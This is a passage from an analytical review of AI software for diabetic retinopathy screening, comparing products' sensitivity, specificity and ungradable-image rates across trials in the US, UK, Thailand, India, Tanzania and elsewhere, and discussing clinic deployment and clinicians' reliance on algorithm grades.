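The AEYE-DS results come mainly from company staff. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies in which people who had never used a retinal camera took one photograph per eye. About 88% of patients in the first study needed no dilating drops, compared with 76% in the IDx-DR trial, which is an advantage in a busy practice. The evidence on accuracy is more limited than it appears. The title refers to more than 1,200 patients,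 but 317 of them took part in two of the studies and so count twice. Sensitivity in the first study was 93%, or 53 of about 57 patients with the disease, with a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 97%. This overlaps considerably with the interval for IDx-DR, 81.8% to 91.2%.

### The same products in other populations

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024), IDx-DR had 95.9% sensitivity for referable DR but only 68.5% specificity. About 48% of its positive results were correct, compared with 73% (173 of 238) in the earlier American trial. RetCAD, another product, had 88.0% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity in the same study, so difficult photographs cannot fully explain the change in IDx-DR's results. A more sensitive setting or graders who missed mild disease could explain IDx-DR's higher sensitivity and lower specificity, but the overall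 figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

EyeArt's specificity has varied even more, from 88% in its US trial to 54.0% in a UK study of some 30,000 patients, where sensitivity was 95.7%. Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues (*Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, 2025) tested it on 128 people in Oslo and found 89.7% sensitivity and 83.0% specificity for referable disease. Only about 29 eyes had referable disease, so the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain. One of the two cameras was a widefield model that nobody had validated with EyeArt, and the researchers cropped its images to fit. The FDA clears these products for named cameras, but European rules allow any retinal camera, so a European clinic can easily run the software on images unlike those in the trial.

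### Google's system in Thailand and India

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested Google's system in Thailand, which had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, they compared the algorithm's grades on 25,326 gradable images with those of the ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians who grade photographs for the national screening programme across 13 health regions. International retinal specialists set the reference standard.

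| | Algorithm | Regional graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, moderate or worse DR | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Specificity, moderate or worse DR | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity, referable DME | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Images missed, of 398 with proliferative disease | 18 | 56 |
| Sensitivity, moderate or worse DR, adjusted | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Specificity, moderate or worse DR, adjusted | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The adjusted figures are the better guide because the specialists mostly graded images on which the algorithm and the regional grader disagreed. When the two agreed, the researchers generally took their shared grade as correct, so disease that both had missed did not count against either. To estimate the effect, the specialists graded a random 5% of the images on which the two agreed, and confirmed the shared grade for 96.2% of them. Applying the resulting error rate to the rest lowered both sensitivities by more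 than ten points but hardly changed the gap between them.

The algorithm detected more disease overall than the human graders, but the gap varied by region. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 91%, and in one region it was slightly higher than the algorithm's. On images where none of its scores exceeded 0.7, the algorithm's specificity was far below the graders'. The comparison excluded about 4,600 images that the algorithm, the grader or both had judged ungradable. It also excluded images with other retinal diseases, which a clinic cannot do in advance.

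Google's system then went into routine use in southern India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it after it had screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. The researchers sampled one image from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites and compared the algorithm's grades with those of US ophthalmologists, who graded the images without using its results. For severe or proliferative DR, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The algorithm graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral. When the researchers also counted DME as sight-threatening disease, the algorithm failed to refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease.

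Few products have had any published check after release. This check is reassuring about the worst disease, but less so about the share of photographs the system can grade. The system could not grade 20.9% of them for DR, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. The programme refers patients with ungradable images, and the sample had 947 such images, more than the 674 that the system graded as moderate or worse. The accuracy figures cover only gradable images, and the researchers had also excluded any image on which the three graders did not reach a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest.

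### Several products on the same patients

Google, its partners or the makers of the other systems took part in most of these studies. In 2021, an independent team led by Aaron Lee at the University of Washington reported results for seven algorithms tested on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Washington State and Georgia. Sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90%, according to the Retinal Physician review, and one algorithm found only 74.42% of proliferative cases. Pearson reported in *Eye AI performs unexceptionally in clinical settings* that the human graders were more accurate than six of the algorithms and tied with the seventh. Lee called it "alarming" that products already in use performed so inconsistently.

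The published results did not name the seven companies, so clinics could not use them to choose a product. The algorithms are also at least five years old, but accuracy still varies widely. An Indian government-backed evaluation, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.74% and specificities from 14.25% to 96.01%.

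Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial systems, which they identified by name, on all 202,886 screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022, and analyzed the 201,438 visits with complete grades. No company had used these images to develop its system, and none could see the human grades. The last column of the table includes everyone the system flagged for any reason.

| System | Sensitivity, referable DR | Sensitivity, proliferative DR | False positive rate | All visits flagged |
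|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as the programme's first graders on R2 or R3 disease. Those graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable. However, they found some DR in 98.4% of the proliferative cases, and a second grader checks every patient in whom the first found any DR. The 98.4% figure is arguably the fairer comparison for software that would decide whether a person looks at the photographs. By that measure, EyeArt, NEC and DRISTi matched or beat the first graders,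 and the other five did slightly worse. The reference standard is somewhat biased in favour of the human graders, though.

The researchers invited 25 companies, and 17 did not take part. Those 17 included Google and the makers of IDx-DR, iPredict and SELENA+, the system used in Singapore's national programme. Companies that expected poor results may have been more likely to decline.

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a smaller test in Tanzania that did include SELENA+. Charles Cleland and colleagues ran four systems, three of which had also been in the London study, on 2,068 photographs from 689 people screened in the Kilimanjaro region. Graders from the English programme set the reference standard. The sensitivities below count patients as referable if the graders could not read their images.

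| System | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, London | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

SELENA+ had 91.8% sensitivity and 72.9% specificity in Tanzania. It missed one of the 93 patients with proliferative disease, and the other three systems missed none. Of the three products tested in both London and Tanzania, OphtAI was the most sensitive and least specific in London, but the least sensitive and most specific in Tanzania. The versions and thresholds may have differed between the studies, and the Tanzanian study was too small to show which product was best. Still, a health service could not have predicted how the products would rank in Tanzania from the London results.

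Positive results were also more often correct in Tanzania than in London. More than half of the Tanzanian patients (379 of 689) had referable disease, so about 79% of those Remidio flagged had it, compared with 39% in London.

### A worked example for 1,000 patients

In the London study, about 12% of visits involved referable disease. At that rate, 1,000 patients would include 120 with referable disease and 880 without. With a sensitivity of 84.2%, MONA would flag about 101 of the 120 (0.842 × 120) and miss about 19. With a false positive rate of 13.5%, it would also flag about 119 of the 880 (0.135 × 880). The same calculation for EyeArt and NEC gives the rest of the table.

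| Per 1,000 patients | MONA | EyeArt | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referable patients flagged | 101 | 118 | 118 |
| Referable patients missed | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Other patients flagged | 119 | 350 | 612 |
| Patients left for people to grade | 220 | 468 | 730 |
| Patients cleared by software alone | 780 | 532 | 270 |
| Positive predictive value | 46% | 25% | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

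NEC catches 17 more patients than MONA but leaves 510 more for people to grade, about 30 for each extra case. If a programme uses the software for triage, graders would have to spend time on these extra patients. If no one checks the software's result, 612 people without referable disease would go to an eye clinic. NEC's negative predictive value is very high, but a system that cleared patients at random would reach 88% here, because 88% of the patients have no referable disease.

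Few of the 19 patients MONA misses are the ones a doctor would worry about most. In the London data, about 97% of its misses were eyes graded R1M1, which means mild retinopathy with suspected macular disease. But over two years of screening in one part of London, MONA also cleared about 63 visits with proliferative DR, and NEC cleared about ten.

### Why the results differ so much

Differences in threshold account for much of the variation. Some products flag almost any retinopathy, while others are set closer to the level that warrants referral. NEC flagged 96.6% of London patients with mild DR and a healthy macula, and MONA flagged 44.1%. England counts all of these flags as false positives. Many would be true positives in an American trial, which counts ETDRS level 35 as disease. This difference probably explains part of the fall in EyeArt's specificity between its US trial and London.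 Six of the eight products also offered a second threshold for more severe disease, which reduced false positives. At that threshold, some of the products still detected nearly all R2 and R3 disease.

Different thresholds do not fully explain the differences in accuracy, because some systems separate diseased from healthy eyes better than others. EyeArt caught about as many referable cases as NEC with far fewer false alarms. It also caught more referable cases than EyeCheckup and DRISTi, with fewer false alarms. Among patients with no visible retinopathy, the share flagged ranged from 4.3% for MONA to 61.4% for NEC, and a low threshold for mild disease does not by itself justify flagging healthy eyes.

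Mild retinopathy with suspected macular disease (R1M1) made up 18,620 of the 24,479 referable visits in London, about three-quarters, so a system's overall sensitivity depends largely on how well it detects this group. Sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3% for R1M1, compared with 96.7% to 99.8% for R2. Human graders could see the patient's visual acuity, which affects the M1 grade in England, but the software could not. When Rudnicka and colleagues also counted every patient with acuity of 6/12 or worse as flagged, the lowest overall sensitivity rose from about 84% to 87%, and the number of patients who needed human grading increased only slightly.

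The cases the systems missed were rarely urgent. Among 18,887 visits with referable disease and good acuity, each system cleared between 5 and 24 patients who later had an urgent hospital referral for DR. Most of the other patients it missed went to surveillance photography within six months.

MONA's sensitivity was 90.2% in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. DRISTi's false positive rate was about 27% in the younger group and 66% in the older. Older people have more cataracts and smaller pupils, which make the photographs worse. Human graders also find these photographs harder to grade. Across two London programmes, first graders marked 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest.

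**Ungradable images.** In the Indian data, Google's system could not read 32.5% of images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger ones. Its designers chose a strict quality check to protect accuracy on the remaining images, even though this meant more referrals. Other products are more likely to grade a poor image. Judging from the London results, MONA cleared nearly two-thirds of the visits that human graders ultimately marked ungradable, while NEC cleared about one in six. MONA may have read some of those photographs correctly, but there is no human grade to check its results against, and a patient with a cataract too dense to photograph through needs an eye examination anyway. Excluding ungradable images raised sensitivity in both London and Tanzania, and the four systems in the Tanzanian study then ranged from 91.2% to 96.6%.

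**The reference standard.** When a human grader misses a microaneurysm that the software detects, the software's correct result is counted as a false positive. Rudnicka and colleagues cite estimates that human graders miss 11% of mild DR and 2% to 4% of referable disease. A false positive rate of 4.3% among patients graded "no DR" may therefore include some real disease, but human error is far too rare to explain a rate of 61.4%. When the grader and the software miss the same disease, both appear more accurate than they are, as the Thai adjustment showed. Panels of specialists reduce these errors, but no health service could afford to have one grade 200,000 visits.

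### Results by ethnic group

Retinal pigment varies between people, so a network trained mostly on one population might do worse on another. Trials run for regulatory approval are too small to rule this out. The IDx-DR trial detected no effect of race on sensitivity, but it included only 198 patients with the disease and could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

The North East London study is a far better test. Of the visits analyzed, 32% were by White patients, 17% by Black patients and 39% by South Asian patients. The study was large enough to include 1,978 visits with proliferative disease.

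| System | Sensitivity: White | Black | South Asian | False positives: White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
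| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

Rudnicka and colleagues describe the systems as equitable, and the evidence supports this for R2 and R3 disease, where a given system's sensitivity typically differed by less than two percentage points between groups. The claim needs qualifying for referable disease as a whole, because six of the eight systems were less sensitive in Black patients than in White patients, by 0.9 to 7.3 points. These differences came mainly from R1M1, where the human grades are also least reliable, so errors in the reference standard may explain some of the gap.

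DRISTi and Retmarker had lower sensitivity and fewer false positives in Black and South Asian patients. This would be expected if the systems gave those groups lower scores, making a single threshold stricter for them. MONA and EyeArt showed the opposite pattern. EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease and 35.8% of White ones. In triage, the extra flags would only add to the graders' work, but in autonomous use they would send more Black patients to a specialist unnecessarily.

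Ethnic labels are a crude way to look for such problems, because retinal pigment overlaps heavily between groups. The Retinal Physician review recommends also reporting results by a retinal pigment score, which software calculates from the photograph. Developers would also struggle to check their training data by ethnicity, since fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets include patient demographics.

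## What happens when the systems are used in clinics

The software performs only one of the several steps in a screening visit. A nurse or medical assistant has to photograph an eye that may have a small pupil or a cataract. Many systems then send the photograph over the internet to a server, where the software may reject it. If there is a result, someone has to explain it to the patient and arrange follow-up. The fullest account of how these steps go wrong comes from Thailand, where Google's researchers observed nurses using the company's system.

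### How Thai clinics worked before

Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients (*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups, and an ophthalmologist elsewhere decided whom to refer.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes this routine. Most nurses felt able to recognize an abnormal retina but could not grade it. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Nurses emailed the normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the ophthalmologist usually replied one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually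 got an answer within days. The process could take up to ten weeks, whereas Google's system could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes.

Nurses hoped for speed, and they also expected to improve their own grading by comparing it with the system's. One nurse said of doctors who dismissed their readings, "They don't believe us," and several wanted evidence to show those doctors.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months, observing screening sessions and interviewing staff.

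### Taking the photograph

Most screening cameras are non-mydriatic, meaning they work without drops to widen the pupil. They still need a pupil about 3.5 to 4 mm wide, and many older patients have smaller pupils. Drops solve this but add a wait of 20 to 30 minutes, and in a few people they can trigger acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye. An Indian project described in *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (2025) had participants sit in low light for four to six minutes so their pupils would widen naturally. This requires a room that staff can darken. Lighting varied among the Thai clinics, and poor lighting was one cause of ungradable photographs.

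The camera matters too. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 19,408 photographs that the Thai programme took in 2015 and 2017, before the Google study. Specialists judged 20.9% of them ungradable. The share for each camera can be calculated from the paper's counts.

| Camera | Megapixels | Photographs | Ungradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 2,422 | 42.9% |
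| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 4,016 | 19.3% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 2,239 | 15.4% |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 778 | 5.8% |
| Kowa VX 10α | 12.3 | 846 | 13.9% |
| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 3,542 | 11.5% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 1,742 | 28.3% |
| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 3,823 | 21.8% |

The two-megapixel camera had by far the highest rate of ungradable photographs, but among the sharper cameras, resolution made little consistent difference. The sharper of the two Kowa Nonmyd 7 versions had a much higher rate than the other. Different clinics used different cameras on different patients, so some of the variation probably comes from the patients and operators, and a new camera would solve only part of the problem. Patients with ungradable photographs averaged 66 years old, compared with 58 for the others.

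The operator's skill probably also affects whether a photograph can be graded. In a Temple University study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care clinics were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. Clinic staff in the US trial of IDx-DR did far better after brief training, but clinics do not always match that in routine practice. David Myung, who launched Stanford's screening programme, told Fortune (2024) that staff there needed time to learn to take photographs the software could read.

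### Upload and rejection

Google's system in Thailand analyzed photographs on a remote server, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., yet the clinic could screen only ten people in the first two hours. Some patients had to come back another day because of delays, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

Software that runs on the camera does not need to upload images. The Indian project used a smartphone-based camera with an offline algorithm for community screening. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar setup in a general outpatient department in Liberia. Well-equipped hospitals have other delays. Stanford took about a year to get the technology through its cybersecurity and IT systems.

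Google's software checked the quality of each photograph that reached the company's server and rejected more than a fifth of them. The developers had trained the network on high-quality photographs, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

Under the original protocol, when the system rejected a photograph, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some retook the photograph or tried to edit it until the system would accept it. Editing is riskier than retaking because changing the brightness or contrast could hide the small dark spots that the network needs to detect.

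The nurses' complaint is understandable, but their impression that an eye was healthy is weak evidence that it was. In the earlier comparison, the Thai programme's regional graders, some of them nurses, missed about a quarter of cases of moderate or worse disease. The rejected photographs were also the hardest to read.

During the study, Google's team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether the patient needed a referral. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. But patients with rejected photographs again depended on a specialist's review, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. The change was a step toward the process that Abràmoff, the founder of IDx-DR's maker, recommended to MIT Technology Review, in which people use an AI system but discuss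 uncertain cases instead of simply rejecting them.

The rejection rate does not seem to have fallen much since. In the later Tamil Nadu check, the software rejected about a fifth of the photographs. If the rejected photographs included every one that the ophthalmologists could not grade, more than a third of them were readable by a person.

### What the nurse tells the patient

When the system worked, nurses could tell patients the result during the visit and start a referral immediately. Beede told MIT Technology Review about one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients cared more about how the visit went than about whether a person or a machine had read their photographs.

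Because results were immediate, nurses also had to deliver the bad news. A referral could mean a long journey and a lost day's pay for the patient, sometimes only because a photograph was dark. This worried some nurses enough that they discouraged patients from taking part in the study. This workaround is easy to overlook because the nurse never disagrees with a result, and patients who decline the test are not counted in sensitivity or specificity.

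The nurse's advice may have been reasonable for an individual patient. If it was common, though, the people most likely to miss out were those who lived far from a hospital, many of whom probably had little other chance of an eye examination. Such advice could also make a study's results look better than results in routine care, since patients who find travel easy are more likely to enroll and to follow a referral.

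### The prospective study in Thailand's programme

Google's system also underwent a formal accuracy test in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result and referral recommendation during the visit. For safety, regional retina specialists also read every photograph. A separate panel of specialists set the reference standard.

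The main outcome was vision-threatening disease, meaning severe NPDR, proliferative DR or DME.

| | Algorithm | Specialists who over-read |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The specialists missed about 15 of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease and the algorithm missed about nine, a difference in sensitivity larger than chance would easily explain. Specificity was practically the same. Over-reading, in which a specialist reviews the algorithm's grades, makes the programme safer if the specialist can only add referrals, but a specialist who can also cancel them might cancel some that the algorithm got right.

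The study referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular edema, ungradable photographs or poor vision, which gives a sense of how many people could face the journeys that worried the nurses. If Thailand met its 60% screening goal and referred patients at the same rate, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or nearly 570 for each of its roughly 1,500 ophthalmologists. The real figure might well differ, because the study excluded people already diagnosed with advanced disease and its nine sites may not be typical.

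In a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Amy Yuan and Aaron Lee called its likely benefits, including better attendance after an immediate result and less work for human graders, "implied but unproven". They noted that the programme's ordinary graders are not retina specialists, so a scheme pairing the algorithm with them could perform differently. They also listed practical problems that had no established solution, including slow internet, camera and operator faults, and the lack of a universal electronic records system. They argued that even perfect detection would not help much if the health service lacked the capacity to treat the extra patients.

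### What Google's team concluded

*Lessons learned from translating AI from development to deployment in healthcare* (Widner, Virmani and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes what Google's staff learned in India and Thailand. The company's summary, *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, lists five lessons. The quality of training data matters more than the quantity, and the data should include photographs as poor as those taken in clinics. AI specialists need to work with clinicians, designers and regulatory experts. Good results in a controlled test may not carry over to clinics. Developers should design the system around the people who use it. Someone has to keep monitoring its accuracy after launch, because patients and conditions change.

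Most of this advice is general, but two points have specific evidence behind them. Adding the software sometimes led clinics to make unplanned changes to how they scheduled and educated patients. Google did later evaluate its system in routine use, in Tamil Nadu. The first lesson has been harder to put into practice, judging by the share of photographs the system still could not grade there.

### Later deployments

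An Australian trial reduced the staff's role in a different way. Patients photographed their own eyes with an automated camera in the waiting rooms of general practices, endocrinology clinics and an Aboriginal health service. Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, enrolled 863 people at five sites. The software agreed with human grading in 93.3% of cases. Its specificity was 96.1% and its sensitivity was 83.7%, so it missed about one referable case in six. The agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because these figures imply that only about 23% of the cases were referable, so software that cleared everyone would have been right 77% of the time.

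Each participant received a printout with a code linking to the results and took it to the medical appointment, according to *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial*, an account from the Centre for Eye Research Australia, where some of the researchers work. The protocol referred anyone with referable disease or ungradable photographs. In the survey, 85% of care providers and 86% of patients were highly satisfied with the system. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether doctors acted on the printout, since a doctor can like a tool and still ignore its result. The centre does say that more patients need to act on their referrals.

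*Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes an Israeli endocrinology clinic where a positive result from AEYE-DS prompted a conversation with the physician and an automatic referral to the hospital's own retina clinic, so staff had less opportunity to ignore it. Of 256 patients, 76 tested positive. Fewer than half of those completed the examination at the retina clinic, though some may have gone elsewhere.

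Berrada, Crenier and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system in an endocrinology clinic at Erasmus Hospital in Brussels. A retinal specialist independently graded all the photographs. The main analysis included 353 of the 405 patients screened, and the system's sensitivity was 88.9% and its specificity 98.7%. These are good figures, but the study was designed to measure accuracy, so it offers little evidence on whether the clinic's doctors would have relied on the software without the specialist.

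The largest of these recent programmes had the least favourable results. In a talk reported by Bonavitacola (2026) in *AAO 2026*, Grayson Armstrong described how Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, installed cameras with AI software in 20 clinics over three years. Before starting, the team made sure that eye specialists would accept the referrals. The primary care doctor and the patient got the result within 30 seconds, but the software could give a result in only 72% of examinations. Each clinic had at least 500 patients with diabetes, yet the clinics had performed just over 4,000 examinations in total, so at most about 40% of these patients had been photographed. Some cameras, however, had not been in place for long.

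| Setting | No usable result |
|---|---|
| Temple, primary care, medical assistants | 42.5% of photographs |
| Mass General Brigham, 20 clinics | 28% of examinations |
| Thailand, 11 clinics, nurses | More than 20% of photographs |
| Temple, specialty clinics, trained photographer | 14.5% of photographs |
| Australia, patients photographing themselves | 13.4% of photographs |
| Israel, novice operator | 4.3% of patients |

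The rows differ in software, camera and unit of counting, so their order is only a rough guide. The photographer's experience cannot fully explain the differences, because the novice in Israel had the fewest failures. AEYE-DS needs one photograph of each eye, while IDx-DR and several others need two, so a blink or a small pupil is more likely to make the set unusable. The software also varies in how strictly it judges photographs. In Australia, it called slightly fewer photographs ungradable than the human graders did (13.4% compared with 15.6%), the reverse of the pattern in Tamil Nadu.

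### Eye conditions that mislead the software

Some eye conditions cause errors even when the photograph passes the quality check that rejects obviously poor images. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, looked for such conditions among 1,748 people with type 2 diabetes, with an average age of 67, in Funing County, a poorer rural part of eastern China. An ophthalmologist examined the front of each eye with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light, and dilated the pupils where it was safe. Software called EVisionAI then graded two photographs per eye, and two ophthalmologists set the reference standard.

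Overall, the software detected 90.6% of eyes with any DR, with a specificity of 99.0%. Sensitivity was 91.4% with dilation and 87.4% without. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the undilated group included people whose eyes were unsuitable for dilating drops, so the benefit of dilation is uncertain. Xue and colleagues think undilated photographs are good enough for a village health center without an ophthalmologist.

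The conditions studied included blurring, usually from a cataract or a small pupil, and a tessellated fundus, in which the large blood vessels beneath the retina show through in a striped pattern. Tessellation is more common in older people and in long, short-sighted eyes. The table shows how many diseased eyes the software detected. Early-stage disease here includes moderate DR, for which an American doctor would refer the patient.

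| Photograph | Early-stage DR detected | Vision-threatening DR detected |
|---|---|---|
| None to moderate tessellation | 289 of 362 (79.8%) | 180 of 184 (97.8%) |
| Severe tessellation | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Clear to moderately blurred | 256 of 326 (78.5%) | 153 of 154 (99.4%) |
| Severely blurred | 50 of 65 (76.9%) | 38 of 41 (92.7%) |

Severe tessellation had the biggest effect on the detection of early disease, presumably because microaneurysms and small hemorrhages are hard to distinguish against the stripes. Dilation did not make up for it. Only 28 eyes were in that group, so the true rate could be well above or below 60.7%.

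The few missed eyes with vision-threatening disease are more worrying. All of them had severe degeneration of the vitreous, in which the gel becomes partly liquid and forms clumps and haze. The clumps hid hemorrhages, and the software marked some clumps as hard exudates. The software graded these eyes too low, in some cases despite a clear photograph, so a stricter quality check would not have caught them all. A cloudy vitreous can result from earlier bleeding or years of poorly controlled blood sugar, so these patients are more likely to have severe disease.

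Xue and colleagues recommend that an ophthalmologist examine patients with severe vitreous degeneration, whatever the software's grade. These patients are hard to identify in clinics that rely on the software because they have no eye specialist. In this study, an ophthalmologist identified the condition with a slit lamp, and such clinics will usually have neither.

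## What doctors do when they see the algorithm's grade

When the software assists a doctor, its grade changes a patient's care only if it changes the doctor's decision. The cases that matter most are therefore those where the doctor and the software disagree.

### Measuring reliance

When a doctor and the software disagree on a yes-or-no referral decision, one of them is right, and the doctor either changes the decision or keeps it.

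| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong | Mistake corrected | Under-reliance |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | Over-reliance | Mistake avoided |

Each kind of error has its own rate:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers given up for wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

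$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers kept despite right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

Suppose a doctor disagrees with the software about 100 patients, and the software is right about 70 of them. The doctor switches to the software's grade in 42 of those 70 cases and in 9 of the other 30. Under-reliance, the share of correct grades the doctor rejected, is 28 out of 70, or 40%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong grades the doctor accepted, is 9 out of 30, or 30%. The total of 51 switches does not measure how many were correct. The doctor ends up right about 63 patients, fewer than the 70 they would have gotten right by always accepting the software's grade, because overruling the software helps only if the doctor is good at recognizing its mistakes.

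Automation bias is the usual explanation for over-reliance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, which includes both commission errors, where people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, where they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out.

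### Recording the first opinion

Calculating either rate requires knowing what the doctor thought before seeing the software's advice. If the software wrongly clears a patient and the doctor agrees, the doctor may have trusted the software or may have missed the disease independently. Omission errors are especially hard to detect because, when a doctor only glances at a photograph the software has cleared, there is no record of what a careful look would have found. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends recording the doctor's initial decision, the software's result and the final decision, and counting both the correct decisions that became wrong and the wrong ones that were corrected.

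Writing down an answer can make a doctor more reluctant to change it. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the software's result agreed with it less often than those who saw the result and the X-ray together. An experiment that records first opinions may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a clinic where the grade appears beside the photograph.

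Some researchers avoid this problem by holding two sessions, one without advice and one with it. But doctors sometimes change their minds about a difficult image even without advice, so this design estimates the average effect of advice better than its effect in any single case.

### The ReVision reader study

Guo and colleagues, who developed the ReVision model, published a detailed breakdown of such decisions in December 2025. They recruited 33 ophthalmologists, from graduate students to chief physicians, at 12 Chinese institutions. Each diagnosed the same 154 retinal photographs from a list of 21 conditions, a much broader task than grading DR. After recording a diagnosis and a confidence rating, the doctor saw the five diseases and five lesions the model rated most likely, along with heatmaps of the suspicious areas, and could then change the diagnosis.

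Doctors' accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2% when they saw the algorithm's grade. Trainees improved most, from 51.5% to 75.5%, while the most senior doctors gained roughly nine percentage points. With the grade, all four experience groups scored between 72% and 76%.

Trainees changed 75.4% of the first answers that the model's top suggestion contradicted, and experts changed 42.6%. About half of the trainees' first answers were wrong, so they had more reason to change them, and they finished about as accurate as the chief physicians. Their higher rate of change therefore does not show that they relied on the model too much.

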